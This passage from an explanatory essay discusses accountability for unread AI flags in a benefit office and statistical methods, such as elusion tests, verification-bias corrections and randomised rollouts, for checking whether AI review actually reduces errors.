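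This supports a common reply to worries about blame, that dated records of uninvestigated transactions are good evidence of underfunding. Without them, managers could more easily claim that nobody had noticed anything. The case also complicates the industry's account of defensive reporting, because one of the biggest banks was reporting important transactions late in the same years that banks complained of having to report too much. The two problems can occur together, since staff who spend their days on doubtful reports have less time for serious ones.

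Other banks may still draw the wrong lesson from the $1.2 billion penalty for late and missing reports, which is far more memorable than the April proposal to give isolated misses less weight. By comparison, AmSouth Bank's $50 million penalty was among the largest that Takáts cited in 2006. A compliance officer who reads only the headline would file more reports, while one who reads the charges would hire and train more investigators, which is the care that supporters of strict liability hope for. The Italian inspections suggest that at least some banks respond with this kind of care.

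### Who should answer for a flag that nobody opened

| Who answers for unread flags | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer whose queue they were in | Hurried checks, and passing doubtful cases on | Reviewers don't choose how many flags they get |
| The organisation, for every unread flag | More staff, or fewer flags | It can avoid blame by looking for less |
| The managers who set the threshold and the staffing | Matching flags to review capacity | Somebody has to judge whether they provided enough staff |
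| The software's supplier | Fewer false flags | Suppliers don't decide how many people check the flags |

An organisation that must answer for every unread flag can comply by having the AI flag fewer cases, even if it then misses more errors. The benefit office could use the stricter AI, open all 12,950 flags and correct 2,400 errors. It could also raise the threshold until the AI flagged 100 claims, open all of them and correct fewer than 100 errors. The rule would treat both choices alike because neither leaves a flag unread.

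Holding managers responsible for the threshold and the staffing fits the problem better. A manager would have to write down, before anything went wrong, how many flags the staff could review, which ones they would leave, and why. In the benefit office, the manager would have to admit that 34,250 flags will go unopened under the looser AI and justify choosing it over the stricter one. The Wolfsberg Group's advice to explain expected misses to supervisors is similar, as is the American proposal to focus on serious failings. Managers could use a written policy to excuse a tiny review team, so supervisors would have to examine the budget as well as the policy, as the Treasury did with Bank of America.

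Takáts's reporting fee could also work inside an organisation. At £270 a review, the benefit office could charge the team that runs the AI about £14.6 million to check all the looser system's flags, or £3.5 million for the stricter one's. If there were enough staff to open every flag, the looser system would correct 1,200 more errors than the stricter one, at about £9,300 for each extra error. The team would have to justify that cost before it lowered the threshold. But if the charge were too high, the team would stop raising flags that were worth checking.

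Reviewers would still be responsible for careless work on the flags they opened. To judge that fairly, a court or employer needs to know how many flags the reviewer had that day and how much time they had for each. A system that logs every flag can easily record both.

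## How to tell whether total errors have fallen

A log of flags shows how reviewers handled flagged cases. It contains no information about errors in the cases the AI passed, because nobody opened them. In the benefit office, the looser AI passed 945,750 of the million claims, and 500 of those contain an error.

### Why counting finds misleads

If the office checks only flagged claims, the AI has flagged every error the office knows about, so its sensitivity looks like 100% when it is really 90%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. In studies of AI for thyroid nodules (lumps in a gland in the neck), for example, researchers usually had a confirmed diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* therefore predicts that the AI will do worse among ordinary patients.

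Checking a sample of unflagged cases helps only if the calculation accounts for the fraction checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds five. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling up each group's results to include the people without biopsies gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the true sensitivity is about 57%.

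Even the corrected figure depends on a few people. If two of the 40 biopsies had found cancer, the estimate would be 77%, and if one had, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported 100% sensitivity because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have cut that figure to 70%.

Corrections are a better measure than flags, but they can mislead if the number of incoming errors changes. Caseworkers who know that software will read every claim might take less care themselves. If they let through 1,700 more errors, the office would correct about 1,730, which would look like progress, but about 4,970 would remain, compared with 4,920 when the office had no AI.

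### An estimate before launch

The office therefore needs to know how many errors there are before it starts using the AI. Specialists can investigate a random sample of claims in depth, as DWP does for Universal Credit and state auditors do for food benefits. A sample of 4,000 claims, about the size of DWP's, would contain about 20 errors. The office could then estimate that the total is between 3,100 and 7,700.

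The office can run the AI on the same 4,000 claims without showing the investigators its results. If the AI flags 18 of the 20 errors, its true sensitivity is probably between 68% and 99%. This range is wide, but it comes from the office's own claims rather than a supplier's marketing material.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show what can go wrong without such a test. Their system estimated which lung cancer patients would die within two years and cleared low-risk patients without human review. After they adjusted the scores to suit a group in which deaths were less common, the share of patients who needed review fell from 100% to 42.5%. The usual measure of the system's reliability barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system cleared, on average, 39% of the patients who went on to die. Because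 most patients survived, the system could miss many of the deaths and still be right about nearly everyone.

Li and colleagues adjusted the scores on one set of patients, chose the threshold on a second and measured the misses on a third. An office that used the same claims for all three steps would be testing the AI on cases already used to fit it. The study included only 28 deaths, so the 39% figure is very uncertain.

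### Sampling the cases that the AI passed

In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of hundreds of thousands, and uses software or keyword searches to pick out the likely ones. To check for relevant documents that the search missed, lawyers routinely read a random sample of the discarded ones. This is called an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

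FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* reproduces a 2023 order in an American patent dispute. Deal Genius read 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set of 662,502 discarded documents would include about 530 relevant ones. Because Deal Genius found only two, the true number could be from about 70 to 2,000.

A later keyword search found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. The special master, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, thought this cast doubt on the test. But the search result is weak evidence against the test, because a sample of only 0.4% of the documents would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten.

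The benefit office can test its AI in the same way. A random check of 1,000 unflagged claims has a 59% chance of finding no errors and a 31% chance of finding one. When a check finds none, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of claims checked. For 1,000 claims that is 0.3%, so the AI could have missed as many as about 2,800 errors across all unflagged claims. If it had missed that many, its sensitivity would be 62% instead of 90%.

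More checks narrow the range but leave staff less time for flagged cases. The table assumes that staff work at the pace of DWP's Targeted Case Review, 1.07 reviews a day, for 220 days a year.

| Unflagged claims checked | A typical result | Plausible number of missed errors | Staff time | Corrections lost from unopened flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No errors | up to 2,800 | 4 person-years | 66 |
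| 5,000 | 3 errors | 120 to 1,700 | 21 person-years | 332 |
| 20,000 | 11 errors | 260 to 930 | 85 person-years | 1,327 |

Checking 20,000 unflagged claims gives a useful answer but takes all the office's review capacity. Staff would correct eight or nine errors in the period instead of 1,327. The office could spread the work out by checking 1,000 claims in each of 20 periods and adding up the results, as long as neither the AI nor the claims changed much over that time.

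Lawyers have often used a fixed sample of about 2,400, which is enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes this as an "odd fixation". Two percent of the unflagged claims would be about 19,000, nearly four times the total number of errors in the office. If the sample contains no errors, the estimate is more precise, but even after 2,399 clean claims there could still be nearly 1,200 missed errors.

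The elusion rate can also be reassuringly low when the AI is useless. An AI that flagged nothing would leave errors in only 0.5% of unflagged claims. So the office has to compare the errors it estimates the AI missed with the errors it found.

### Errors that reviewers dismissed

An elusion test samples only the documents nobody read, so it misses relevant documents that a reviewer opened and wrongly rejected. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 people reviewed a collection of 45,004 documents, using software that ranked them. The standard check of discarded documents indicated that the reviewers had found 100% of the relevant ones, but a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%.

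O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, found similar gaps in a large Irish lawsuit. Barristers used a leading supplier's software to look for documents on several topics. Compared with an independent reviewer's blind check of every group of documents, the elusion test overstated the share they had found by 16 to 36 percentage points on five topics and understated it by 14 points on a sixth. Two of the researchers had an interest in this result because they developed a rival product that the paper favours, but the Redgrave study supports it.

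Checking whether total errors have fallen means sampling three groups: flags that reviewers confirmed, flags they dismissed and cases nobody opened. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the website of ACEDS, an association for specialists in legal document review, gives a made-up example in which sampling all three lowers the estimated share of relevant documents found from 76% to 37%. It reports that judges in two large American cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, rejected plans to sample only the unread documents. Its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit when the other side's review is checked more strictly.

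Checking a sample of dismissed flags takes the benefit office little work. Staff opened 20,000 flags, corrected 1,327 errors and dismissed the other 18,673 flags. A second check of 1,000 dismissed flags would find about 18 errors, from which the office could conclude that staff had failed to fix between 200 and 530 in total. The office would learn much less from checking 1,000 unflagged claims. If staff chose which flags to open, the office also needs to sample the unopened ones, because a smaller share of those may contain errors.

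The checkers should not know which group a claim came from, because someone who knows that the AI passed a claim expects it to be correct. Mixing the groups also makes errors less rare among the claims being checked, which should help the checkers notice them.

The checkers can also make mistakes. In the Redgrave study, an expert read 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant, then changed ten others to relevant after seeing the AI's reasons for disagreeing. Cameron points out that the AI may have been right or merely persuasive, since nobody more senior judged the changes. If the benefit office's checkers notice only 80% of errors, as its ordinary staff do, their estimate of missed errors will be a fifth too low.

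Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, warn against repeating a test until the result is good. Suppose the AI has missed 2,800 errors. A sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would have only about a 5% chance of showing no errors, but an office that drew five samples would have a 23% chance of getting at least one such result. The office should decide the size and number of samples in advance and report every result.

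### Misses that surface later

Some missed errors come to light without a special check, as interval cancers do in breast screening. The benefit office could count unflagged claims that turn out to be wrong after an appeal or when an employer's records arrive. But people are more likely to complain about being underpaid than overpaid, so the count would overrepresent underpayments. Most missed cases of money laundering probably never come to light.

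Researchers often skip this step even where the records exist. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies and found that programmes using AI detected about as many cancers as ordinary reading did. Only seven of the studies checked a cancer registry for women with normal results, while the other six counted just the cancers that screening found.

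People would also have missed some of the cases that the AI misses. When Bernstein and colleagues simulated using AI to rule out 75% of mammograms, it ruled out 141 cancers that radiologists had caught and 82 that they had missed, so only the 141 counted as lost. The benefit office's experienced staff find 2,000 of the 5,000 errors when they choose their own claims. They might open about 200 of the 500 that the AI misses and correct 160.

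### A comparison group

A comparison group shows what would have happened without AI. Only one of the 13 breast screening studies, the Swedish one, was a randomised trial. Nine applied the AI to old scans and estimated what would have followed, two compared a clinic before and after it introduced AI, and one had radiologists and AI read the same scans. The estimates from old scans depend on guesses about how people would have settled disagreements with the AI, and in a before-and-after comparison, any other change over the same period can look like an effect of AI.

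It is safer to introduce AI review in whole offices chosen at random, and afterwards have specialists investigate a random sample of claims from every office. If the AI instead reviewed a random half of the claims, its flags would take staff time away from the other half. The AI half would then look better partly because the rest had got worse.

This works best where errors are common. If AI cut the share of wrong claims from 24%, the rate in DWP's sample, to 18%, the specialists would need to investigate about 720 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the benefit office, where errors are rare, detecting the same one-quarter reduction would take about 43,000 claims in each group. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because claims within one office tend to resemble each other.

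Organisations that cannot leave some offices without AI for long can introduce it in stages, in random order, and compare the offices that have started with those still waiting. Chicago's gunshot sensors were also introduced in stages, but a random order gives a fairer comparison. The comparison ends when the last office starts, so the gaps between starting dates have to be long enough for errors to show up.

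### What to record

| Measure | In the benefit office, with the looser AI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Residual errors | 3,673, most of them in flags that nobody opened | It is an estimate, and needs a range |
| Corrections | 1,327 | Staff may "correct" a claim that was right |
| Time to action | Days from flag to corrected payment | It looks short if the office leaves out unopened flags |
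| Work displaced | The 1,600 errors staff could have corrected by choosing claims themselves | Nobody knows it without records from before the launch |
| Harm to people wrongly flagged | Delays, lost payments and successful appeals among the 18,341 people whose correct claims staff opened | People who give up never appeal |

AI can move work to another part of the organisation. In one of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues included, AI replaced the second reader and halved the number of initial readings, but about four times as many scans went to arbitration. A programme that recorded only initial readings would have reported a large drop in workload.

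The office should also record the value of errors in pounds, because they differ in size.

### Results that would count against each view

People who favour blanket review expect it to catch errors that reviewing only a sample would miss. They would be wrong about the benefit office if a randomised comparison large enough to detect a useful fall in the errors left after review found none, even if the AI had flagged many errors. The equivalent in cancer screening would be finding many extra cancers early with no fall in advanced cancers or deaths over the following years.

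If residual errors clearly fell in offices that hired no extra reviewers and whose other work didn't slow down, that would be evidence against the concern about overload. Long queues of unopened flags would not outweigh that evidence, because the benefit office has such a queue and still corrects far more errors than random checking would.

The view that flags mainly protect whoever passes them on is harder to test, because few people would admit to filing a useless report for that reason. If the view is right, though, people should file fewer such reports when the penalty for a miss falls. If FinCEN's reform takes effect and low-value reports keep arriving at the same rate, fear of punishment was probably not the main cause. The idea that reviewers take the blame would be weakened if employers repeatedly responded to unread flags by changing thresholds or staffing, without punishing the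 reviewers.

Operations researchers think the outcome depends on matching the number of flags to the staff's capacity to review them. An experiment could give the same AI to two groups of offices, one using the supplier's standard threshold and the other setting its own threshold to suit its staff. If both groups had the same number of remaining errors, the threshold would matter much less than these researchers believe. Their view would also be weaker if the right threshold changed too quickly for managers to keep up.
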